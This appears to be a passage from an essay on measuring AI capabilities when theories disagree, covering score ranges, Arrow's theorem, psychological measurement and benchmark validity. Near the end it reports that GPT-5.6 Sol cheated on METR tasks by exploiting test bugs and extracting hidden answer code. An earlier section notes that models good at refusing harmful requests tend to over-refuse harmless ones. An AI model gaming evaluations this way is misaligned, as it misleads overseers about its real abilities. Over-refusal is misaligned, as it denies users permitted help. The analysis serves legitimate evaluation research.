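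Even when evidence from separate sources agrees, it can mislead. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, imagines a patient with two doctors. Dr Blue reports that she is giving the patient drug X, and Dr Green reports that he is giving drug Y. Each drug is known to help, so each report alone is evidence that the patient will survive the week. But the two drugs together are lethal, so the reports together are evidence that the patient will die. Stegenga allows that this may not be a real failure of agreement, since our knowledge that the drugs interact presumably came from a third source, which conflicts with the other two.

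### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report every value consistent with their data and the assumptions they can defend, instead of adding a doubtful assumption to get a single number. Suppose a system answers 100 mathematics questions, getting 60 right with valid working and another 15 right with faulty working. Its score is 60% if reasoning means following a valid procedure, and 75% if it means reaching the right result. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between these definitions can report that the score lies between 60% and 75%.

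Here are the results for that system and three rivals:

| System | Valid working required | Right result is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 75% |
| Rival 1 | 55% | 58% |
| Rival 2 | 58% | 70% |
| Rival 3 | 65% | 70% |

Rival 1 is behind the original system under both theories, which is clear from the ranges alone because its best score is below that system's worst.

Rival 2 is also behind the original system under both theories, by 2 points and by 5, even though their ranges overlap. It would come out ahead only if we judged it by the lenient theory and the original system by the strict one, and nobody holds a theory that does this. Rival 3's range also overlaps with the original system's, but in this case the ranking is unsettled, since rival 3 is 5 points ahead under one theory and 5 points behind under the other. Evaluators should therefore compare systems one theory at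 a time and report the range of the *differences*, which is 2 to 5 points for rival 2 and −5 to 5 for rival 3.

A range can also be wider than necessary. Suppose two other theories both accept the same 60 answers, but one also accepts 8 of the disputed answers and the other accepts the remaining 7. The system scores 68% under the first theory and 67% under the second, so a reported range of 60% to 75% would be correct but much less precise than it could be.

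None of these ranges includes sampling error. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the margin of error is about 10 points around 60% and 8 points around 75%, so the range for the whole pool is roughly 50% to 83%. More questions would shrink those margins, but the 15-point gap between the theories would remain.

Theories that use different units can't be combined into a range, as with an average of 50% and an ability of 0.86. A range also doesn't show which values are more likely. If scores range from 20% to 90% depending on the theory, a reader who is nearly sure that a particular theory is right will learn more from that theory's score alone.

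### Weighting theories by credence

A reader who finds some theories more plausible than others can give each one a *credence*, a probability that it is right, and take an average of their results weighted by credence. This only makes sense if the theories could be right or wrong. The engineer and the cognitive scientist have different purposes, so weights on their theories would express how much each purpose matters rather than how likely each theory is to be true.

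Scores in different units can't be averaged meaningfully, because changing the units can change which system wins even when the systems stay the same. Suppose system A has an accuracy of 70% and an ability of 0.2, system B has an accuracy of 60% and an ability of 0.4, and we weight the two theories equally. If we write the accuracies as 0.7 and 0.6, the averages are 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B, so B wins. If we write them as 70 and 60, the averages are 35.1 and 30.2, so A wins.

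We can, however, average the theories' predictions when they are all about the same quantity. A company might have 60% credence in a theory that predicts a system will process 90% of its invoices correctly, and 40% credence in one that predicts 70%. Its overall forecast should then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%.

A shared outcome also lets the company learn which theory to trust. Suppose the company tries the system on ten invoices and it gets seven right. If each invoice is an independent trial, the probability of this result is about 27% under the second theory and 6% under the first. The company's confidence in the second theory should rise from 40% to about 76%, and its forecast should fall to about 75%.

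### Thirteen views of consciousness

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has weighted rival theories on a much larger scale in its Digital Consciousness Model. Consciousness isn't a capability, since it concerns what a system experiences rather than what it can do. But assessing it raises the same problem, because experts disagree about what it is and nobody can observe it directly in another system.

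*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store of information that the rest of the system can use. Others are looser, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each stance specifies which of 20 general features, such as intelligence or attention, count as evidence of consciousness and how strongly. The features depend on 206 indicators that are easier to check, such as whether a system can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each indicator.

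The calculation for each stance starts with a probability of one in six that the system is conscious, and the evidence then raises or lowers it. Finally, Shiller and colleagues average the 13 results, weighting each stance by how plausible 13 experts considered it. The median results were:

| System | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 |
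| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 |

Weighting the stances equally gave nearly the same figures, partly because the experts disagreed so much that no stance got a dominant weight. The largest weight was about three times the smallest.

Shiller and colleagues calculated an 8% chance that language models are conscious, but they don't endorse that figure because it depends heavily on the starting probability. They chose a starting probability of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. How far the evidence moved the odds is more informative. The odds fell from 0.2 (a probability of one in six) to about 0.087 (a probability of 8%), so the evidence multiplied them by 0.43. As a rough guide, the same multiplier would turn a starting probability of one half into about 30%. The multipliers were 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.05 for ELIZA.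 The order of the four systems stayed the same under every starting probability they tried, so Shiller and colleagues tentatively endorse the comparisons but not the probabilities.

Humans scored higher than chickens and language models on all 13 stances. Chickens scored higher than language models on 11, but language models scored higher on the stances based on cognitive complexity and on resemblance to a person. The weighted average puts chickens far ahead of language models, but an evaluator who accepted only what all the stances support could not conclude which of the two is more likely to be conscious.

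A single average can hide a disagreement. The results for chickens ranged from 0.2 on one stance to 0.82 on another, and were roughly divided between low and high values. A reader who saw only the average, 0.49, might think that most stances gave values near 0.5.

The weights also depend on how one divides up the theories. The model includes two versions of recurrent processing theory, which associates consciousness with feedback loops, so with equal weights it gets two-thirteenths of the total. Splitting another theory in two would nearly double its share. The indicators raise a similar problem, because many of them reflect the same underlying abilities. Shiller and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. They think the model's structure somewhat reduces the risk of counting linked evidence twice.

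The weights in the model come from experts' opinions and don't change with the evidence about each system. The company with the invoices could correct a bad choice of weights by trying a few more invoices. The stances can't be checked this way, because nobody can find out which systems are actually conscious. Theories of moral judgement may have the same problem, because they may not agree on any outcome that could test them.

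### Counting each theory as a vote

When theories provide only rankings, we could order each pair by majority vote. In the first example, theories 1 and 2 put A above B, theories 1 and 3 put B above C, and all three put A above C, so the overall ranking is A, B, C. This ranking goes beyond what all three theories agree on, and it overrules theory 3 about A and B.

Majority voting among three theories cannot pick a best system if their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever system the evaluator declares the best, two of the theories rank another system above it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

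Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one in real results. They counted metrics as votes and compared three older language models on the formal logic questions in MMLU:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

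GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. This high count is not very worrying, because they searched for cycles among 23 language models, which form 1,771 possible trios in each subject. Three random rankings of three models would produce a cycle one time in 18.

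### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. With at least three options and at least two rankings to combine, no rule can always produce a single coherent ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Unanimity*: if every ranking puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
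- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether A comes above B overall depends only on how each ranking orders A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single ranking decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to choosing between scientific theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had listed five criteria that scientists use to choose: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that scientists could reasonably weight these differently, and so that many rules for choosing a theory were acceptable. Okasha treats the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable here, no rule for choosing a theory is acceptable.

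Stegenga proved a similar theorem for evidence. In one of his examples, the voters are kinds of evidence, such as animal experiments and the pattern of cases, and the candidates are hypotheses about whether influenza spreads by direct contact, large droplets or tiny airborne particles. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to multi-task benchmarks, with tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more sensitive its overall ranking is to irrelevant changes.

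Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects that combining evidence differs from voting in important ways, so an impossibility theorem directs attention to the wrong issues. This is a serious objection to voting between theories of a capability, because citizens are entitled to an equal say, whereas a false theory should be given no weight. If theory 3 in the first example is right, B is better than A, however many other theories are on the list.

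Including near-copies of the same theory makes this worse. Suppose all the systems answer the same items, and an evaluator ranks them by majority vote between a skills model, the plain average and the Rasch model. The average and the Rasch model will rank the systems in the same order, so the vote will never produce a cycle, but the skills model will never affect the result.

### Which condition to give up

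The theorem only rules out meeting every condition at once, so an evaluator can avoid the conflict by dropping one. A developer choosing between two drafts of a model doesn't have to drop any, because the theorem applies only when there are at least three options.

Keeping only the comparisons on which all the theories agree means giving up a complete ranking. This approach meets all four of Arrow's conditions, but a single theory's disagreement is enough to exclude any comparison.

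Ranking systems by their average position gives up independence, so adding one system can reverse the order of two others. On high-school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average position for accuracy, speed and length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This pushed Claude-3-Opus down a place for speed but didn't affect GPT-3.5's place, and overall GPT-3.5 rose to fourth while Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth. Adding models caused similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. An evaluator who uses average positions should therefore say which systems were compared, because a developer could improve its own system's place by entering a weak model that beats a rival, but not its own system, on one measure.

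A rule with a dictator need not be strange. Okasha considers one that ranks scientific theories by how well they fit the data and uses simplicity only to break ties. But data contain noise, and a theory can fit better just by matching the noise. A benchmark that ranked systems by accuracy and used cost only to break ties would have the same fault, because an accidental lead of 0.1 points would outweigh any difference in cost.

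Evaluators can also give up the unrestricted domain if some combinations of rankings never occur. Gordienko and colleagues examine several such restrictions. One is that the rankings are *single-peaked*, which means the systems can be arranged along a line so that each ranking places systems lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top system. Suppose three models are arranged by size. A ranking by speed puts the smallest first, a ranking by accuracy puts the largest first, and a ranking by value for money puts the middle one first. The middle model never comes last, so majority voting can't produce a cycle. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do produce a cycle, and they can't be single-peaked on any arrangement because each system comes last once.

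Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. Evaluators can run the same check on rankings from different theories. Passing it guarantees that the overall ranking will be coherent, but the ranking could still be wrong.

Okasha's preferred escape, which he takes from Sen, is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking doesn't show how far apart two options are, or how a gap under one theory compares with a gap under another. Suppose that the three theories in the cycle all predict the percentage of invoices each system will process correctly:

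| Theory | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 55% | 75% |
| Average | 77% | 66% | 68% |

The rankings still form a cycle, but the averages put A first, C second and B third. Averaging works only because every theory predicts the same thing in the same units. Stegenga doubts that such numbers are usually available for scientific evidence. He argues that researchers can often tell that one hypothesis has more support than another, but not exactly how much more, because there are many equally reasonable ways to weigh the quality and relevance of evidence.

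Grades are a possible compromise. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding Arrow's result by having every criterion use the same set of verdicts, and Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, takes up a similar idea. Evaluators could grade a system's reasoning as poor, adequate or good under each theory. Unlike rankings, these grades could show that a system is good under one theory and only adequate under another. But the grades have to mean the same thing under every theory. If "good" means better than most other systems under one theory and fit for unsupervised work under another, combining the grades repeats the mistake of averaging scores in different units.

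## What does measuring under several theories cost?

Evaluators can use ranges, votes or grades only if somebody tests the same systems under each theory. More often, each research group picks its own theory, builds its own test and publishes one set of scores. If two groups measured different things, readers can't average their results, use them to track progress or treat one as a check on the other. Psychologists have had this problem for more than a century, and they have names for two mistakes it causes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ.

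### Jingle and jangle

The jingle fallacy is the mistake of confusing two constructs that share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives an example from personality research, in which two measures are labelled "orderliness". One includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", but someone who does unexpected things may still keep track of their belongings. The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake of assuming that two tests measure different constructs because they have different names. The paper's example is "grit" and "conscientiousness".

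Wulff and Mata (2025) point out in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* that avoiding the jingle fallacy tends to cause the jangle fallacy, and vice versa. Using a few broad labels gives dissimilar tests the same name, while using many narrow ones gives similar tests different names. The same could happen in AI evaluation. If ten laboratories with ten theories all report "reasoning", readers will assume they measured the same thing. If each laboratory invents its own term, readers may not notice that three of the terms mean the same thing.

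Hartman (2026) argues in *Beyond redundancy* that psychologists have paid more attention to jangle because their usual statistics can detect it. Two scales with different names that correlate very highly are probably redundant. Jingle is harder to find because somebody has to question whether tests with the same name measure the same thing. Hartman also warns that researchers who think only about redundancy may merge constructs that differ.

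### Seven scales for depression

Researchers usually measure depression with one scale and then draw conclusions about depression in general, which is safe only if the scales are interchangeable. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), Eiko Fried compared seven common scales and found that they covered 52 symptoms. Only 12% of the symptoms appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in only one.

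Fried measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms that two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0, when they share no symptoms, to 1, when they cover the same ones. The average was 0.36, and individual pairs ranged from 0.26 to 0.61. Two scales with 20 symptoms each would have an index of 0.36 if they shared about half of them. That still leaves enough of a difference to affect research, because a drug that improves sleep but not mood will look better on a scale with more questions about sleep.

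*Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports that total scores on different scales are often only moderately correlated, though scales with different contents could rank patients in nearly the same order if the symptoms usually occur together. The paper adds that the choice of scale can affect which patients a study enrols and which it counts as recovered.

The figure of 0.36 also depends on what counts as the same symptom. If one scale asks about waking too early and another about trouble falling asleep, they share a symptom if we count both as insomnia, but not if we count them separately. So even comparing tests requires some theory of what they measure. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* used a language model to group similar questions and found an average overlap of 0.574 for adult depression questionnaires. It sorted the 21 items of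 the Beck Depression Inventory-II into only 12 symptoms, and broader groups make overlap more likely. Fried, however, thought that the 2017 count probably understated the differences between the scales.

### Tests that hardly anyone uses twice

The seven scales are a small fraction of those available. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* cites a 2006 review that counted more than 280 measures of depression published since 1918. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) examined the American Psychological Association's records of which tests were used in studies across psychology, and found that most measures appeared only once or twice. The association's collection of tests includes 19 different ones called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale".

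Elson and colleagues found no sign that psychologists were converging on standard measures. *A Fragmented Field*, which covers 30 years of records, found that thousands of new constructs and measures appear each year and that fragmentation is getting worse. Both studies rely on the same association's databases, so their findings aren't independent.

Some psychologists want to restrict new constructs and measures. In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues call for a moratorium on new constructs in work psychology. Elson and colleagues want journals to require evidence that a new measure isn't redundant, and a justification for any change to an existing one.

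In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) reply that rival theories need different measures. Psychologists have several theories of psychopathy, for example, and no single questionnaire could represent them all. Tests of general mental ability may have proliferated more than any others, yet they agree closely, and Iliescu and colleagues think this agreement established their validity. They also argue that if a small change to a test makes a finding disappear, the finding was probably never robust.

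This is a good defence of having several tests that researchers compare. It is a weaker defence of a test that somebody uses once and abandons, because nobody finds out whether it agrees with other tests. Iliescu and colleagues themselves want researchers to share information about their measures in an open repository, an idea they take from Elson and colleagues.

Software could help sort existing measures. Wulff and Mata trained a language model to represent the meaning of questionnaire items as lists of numbers, so that items with similar meanings got similar lists. They applied it to 4,452 items from 459 personality scales. From the wording alone, the model predicted how strongly people's answers on different scales would correlate, ignoring whether the correlation was positive or negative. For items it hadn't seen in training, the predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the real figures.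 A researcher could use such predictions to guess which of 15 job satisfaction scales are alike. The method would probably work less well for AI benchmarks, because a mathematics question, unlike a personality item, doesn't describe the behaviour it tests. Its wording doesn't show whether a model will solve it or remember the answer.

### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

Checking whether AI benchmarks with the same label agree requires running many systems on many benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests.

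They then adapted two checks on construct validity. Benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in similar orders (*convergent validity*) and agree less with benchmarks that have other labels (*discriminant validity*). Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones and four more on which the answer format had distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

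Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near zero or negative, so a model's rank on one was almost no guide to its rank on the other. Treating these benchmarks as interchangeable because they share a label would be the jingle fallacy. But Desai and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, because the benchmarks' own descriptions were often vague, so some of the disagreement may come from their grouping. They also point out that a useful measure can have parts that don't correlate. For example, the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five separate signs.

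The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those labelled "reasoning" agreed with each other only about as well as they agreed with those labelled "knowledge". Desai and colleagues checked this with the models' answers to individual questions. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers, and predicted them in two ways. One method gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

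| Benchmarks in each pair | Average gain from using separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two for reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two for refusal | 0.021 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. This looks like jangle, where "reasoning" and "knowledge" are two names for one construct. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to over-refuse, meaning they turned down harmless ones.

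However, Desai and colleagues did not control for a model's overall strength. As with Spearman's general factor, two benchmarks can correlate strongly because both depend on overall strength, even if they have nothing else in common. The study's open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so large differences in overall strength could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. Among models of about equal strength, reasoning and knowledge scores might correlate less strongly.

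Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on their format than on the concept they were labelled as measuring. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Similarly, a benchmark's rankings for gender bias were closer to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias.

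They also found that BBQ, a popular benchmark for bias, may mostly measure reasoning when evaluators use its accuracy score. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

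Stating the assumed theory would help where two designers mean different things by "bias". It would help less with the effects of format, because few designers would consider multiple choice part of their theory of bias. Testing the same systems on several benchmarks can reveal both problems. The whole study took about 1,050 hours of computing time on a high-end chip. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests its results agree with. Scoring the same answers with another measurement model takes very little work. Using a different conceptual theory takes more, because it usually requires new questions.

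### Choosing the theory that flatters

Having several respectable theories also lets developers choose one that favours their own system. Suppose there are five theories of reasoning and two equally good systems, and each theory is equally likely to favour either system. If the five results are independent, each developer has a 97% chance of finding at least one theory that puts its own system ahead. One developer can then truthfully announce that its system reasons better, assuming theory 4, and fill in the Evaluation Card accurately, while its rival truthfully announces the opposite, assuming theory 2. Real theories overlap, so they give developers fewer independent chances, but being able to choose among them is still an advantage.

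Disclosure doesn't solve this because readers learn which theory the developer used but not why. If the developer would have reported theory 4 whatever the result, a lead is some evidence that its system is better. But if the developer tried all five theories and reported the best result, it would have had a lead to announce 31 times out of 32 even if its system were no better than its rival. Readers need to see the other four results or know how the developer chose the theory.

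Psychologists have a similar problem. According to Elson and colleagues, even when authors fully disclose how they scored a test, only someone who reviews many studies will discover that the scoring differs from study to study.

Branford and Kraft describe a related case from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Whether a team chooses among models or among theories in this way, readers see only the best of several numbers. If Meta had disclosed which model produced each score, the scores would have been accurate, but together they still wouldn't have described any one model.

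One remedy, which Elson and colleagues recommend, is for researchers to register their scoring method before they collect data, preferably as computer code, because a description in words leaves room for interpretation. This works in psychology because the participants haven't answered yet. But an AI developer can privately run a public benchmark, see the results under all five theories, and then register the one it likes. The commitment therefore means little unless someone else supplies new questions after the developer has registered its theory.

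Another remedy is to require every developer to report results under the same set of theories. If the set had five theories and developers could claim a lead only when all five agreed, a system no better than its rival would have about a 3% chance of leading under all of them. For depression studies that rely on total scores, *Depression sum-scores don't add up* similarly recommends using several scales at once and trusting only conclusions that hold across them. But somebody has to choose the set, and developers have an interest in which theories it contains. There also has to be a way to add new theories, or the set will itself become a fixed standard.

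Outside evaluators could take the choice of theory away from the people who profit from it, provided they are independent. Branford and Kraft give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI released o3, which it advertised partly by its FrontierMath results. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. An independent evaluator can also favour one theory, but it has less reason to switch after seeing a particular company's results.

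### If everything is intelligent

A more philosophical objection is that a concept with too many theories stops meaning anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept a version of this for intelligence pluralism. If we judge every creature by how well its ways of thinking suit its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is given its environment, and how innovative it is compared with others. These comparisons apply only within a given group of agents, so they don't require a universal scale.

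Their conclusion follows from one very generous theory, on which any way of thinking that works is intelligence, and not from measuring intelligence under several theories. A spam filter would count as intelligent under that theory but not under most others. Under measurement pluralism, an evaluator can report that a system reasons according to one theory and doesn't according to another, and either claim could turn out to be false.

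The concept of reasoning becomes empty if "this system reasons" can mean "this system reasons under some theory or other", because anyone can invent a theory that a given system satisfies. Evaluators can avoid this by always naming the theory. But a critic can still object that if all theories are equally good, a developer can always choose one that its system satisfies. Evaluators who use several theories therefore need standards for which ones to admit.

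### Which theories should count?

Some standards for a theory are fairly uncontroversial. It shouldn't contradict itself or produce circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. Some possible set of answers should count against it. It should also get the clear cases right, which rules out a definition of safety that gives full marks to a program that refuses every request.

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which evaluators would work out what a capability requires before designing a benchmark and reject any benchmark that a system without the capability could pass. The coding benchmark built from a tutorial site would not meet this standard, because a system could pass it from memory.

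These standards can allow more than one theory. For example, reasoning can be coherently defined as reaching right answers to multi-step problems or as following a valid procedure, and a system could fail under either definition. Building regulations similarly rule out dangerous houses without requiring every house to have the same design.

If we also required a theory to be the best, only one might qualify, but which one could depend on the task. The theory that best predicts success at processing invoices may not best predict success at checking proofs. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* considers the traditional hope that research will eventually show which of several overlapping constructs is best overall, and concludes that this rarely happens, because each construct usually has some evidence in its favour. When theories make conflicting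 claims about what causes a system's successes, evidence may leave only one, as provisional pluralists hope.

People can also disagree about the standards, especially about which cases are clear. Someone who believes that no AI system can reason won't accept a correct proof by a language model as a clear case of reasoning. An evaluator who uses the proof to exclude that person's theory has taken a side in the dispute. The standards therefore rest on shared assumptions, but most of these concern measurement in general. People who disagree about reasoning can still agree that a measure shouldn't contradict itself. For reasoning and moral judgement, clear cases will probably exclude only the most absurd theories.

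### What a single theory costs

All these problems would be easier to avoid if everyone used one theory, but that has drawbacks too. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Hasok Chang, the historian of thermometers, makes a general case for keeping rival theories and argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. Its supporters could explain why metals resemble each other by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier, who treated metals as elements, could not explain the resemblance. Chemists had no better explanation until they learned about electrons, more than a century later. Lavoisier's system also wrongly held that heat is a substance, caloric, and that all acids contain oxygen.

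Chang thinks tolerating several theories is partly insurance, because nobody can predict which line of research will succeed. Different theories can also serve different purposes, and researchers can use one theory to correct another or borrow ideas from it. Satellite navigation, for example, combines Newtonian physics for the orbits, quantum physics for the clocks and relativity to correct the clocks.

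Nobody can test what would have happened if more chemists had kept working on phlogiston. Chemists could also have continued to ask why metals are alike without believing in it. But Chang argues that a system of ideas with a false theory at its centre can still preserve good questions that its rival neglects. A measurement realist can accept this because it doesn't require phlogiston to exist.

Kalaitzidis similarly argues that AI developers build systems to do well on a benchmark, and people then come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark rewards. Kalaitzidis calls this the "evaluation trap" and distinguishes it from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target once people aim at the measure. In the evaluation trap, the target itself changes to match the measure. Researchers who start from a different theory are then drawn back to the benchmark's version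 of the capability, because they judge their own work by the usual standards.

Kalaitzidis's example is a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They argue that current AI systems learn essentially nothing after deployment, and propose a system that would learn on its own from observation and action. They draw on cybernetics, in which learning is constant correction by feedback from the surroundings. But their main tests measure how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass both without that kind of feedback. He would cut off the feedback and see whether the system learns less well.

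This is a fair criticism if Dupoux and his colleagues claim that the system learns by a particular mechanism. If they claim only that it learns as quickly as people do, their tests are appropriate. A system that learned a language from as little exposure as a child gets would be a major advance however it worked. The example is weak evidence that dominant benchmarks pull dissenters back, because Dupoux had worked on how infants learn language long before this proposal, and the exposure test may reflect his own theory. Kalaitzidis examines only one paper in detail, and showing that the trap is common would take a survey of many.

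Branford and Kraft describe incentives that make the trap plausible. Laboratories that top a leaderboard gain citations, downloads and trust, so they design systems to compete on it. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark scored automatically by Perspective API, has become a standard measure of toxic language despite its known biases. When Perspective API shuts down, as it is due to, researchers who relied on it may have trouble comparing new results with old ones, so a single standard doesn't guarantee lasting comparability either.

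Psychologists have discussed the same trade-off since 2020, when several large funders announced plans to standardise mental health measurement. Iliescu and colleagues think standardisation can lower validity if funders impose it everywhere, because a test that suits one group or purpose may not suit another. If every study used the same depression scale, the results would be easier to combine, but researchers would learn much less about any of Fried's 52 symptoms that the scale leaves out.

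Research groups can reduce both kinds of cost by adding a small shared test to their own. A laboratory with an unusual theory of reasoning could build the test its theory requires, run it on a few models that other laboratories have also tested, and publish every answer. Other researchers could then see where the results agree and differ, although the laboratory's scores still wouldn't be equivalent to anyone else's.

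## Can a safety decision rest on a score whose theory is disputed?

A score that depends on a disputed theory supports only a conditional conclusion, but a developer has to either release the model or hold it back. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem in June 2026, when three ways of scoring the same model gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20.

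### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the first half of 2026, METR's suite had about 230 software tasks, which took people between one second and more than 20 hours. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks and more often on shorter ones. Because the tasks are measured in human working time, a model might finish a two-hour task in five minutes. METR (2026) has had to correct the common belief that the figure shows how long an AI model can work independently.

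In an analysis from March, METR (2026) gives the measurement model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again the logistic function. This is close to item response theory, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human completion times rather than on how many AI systems fail it, which gives it the kind of independent measure of difficulty that Voudouris and colleagues want. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model's success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 70 minutes or less. Someone deciding whether to let the model do a day's work unsupervised therefore needs a time horizon at a different success rate from someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works.

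The model that caused trouble in June was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

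| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The result depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheats are discarded and 75% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats on all eight attempts, discarding them leaves no data for that task. METR lost several of its most informative long tasks this way.

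Each scoring rule fits a different theory of the capability. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the capability is doing the task within the rules, which is what a customer pays for. But as an estimate of what the model could do, it assumes every attempt with cheating would have failed without it. Discarding those attempts assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on its honest ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting cheating as success treats any route to the accepted result as good enough. That might interest someone worried about models breaking into computer systems, but finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have written the program.

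Part of this dispute is factual. METR could close the loopholes, rerun the tasks and see how often the model succeeds without exploiting them. As things stood, METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

### The same answers with different curves

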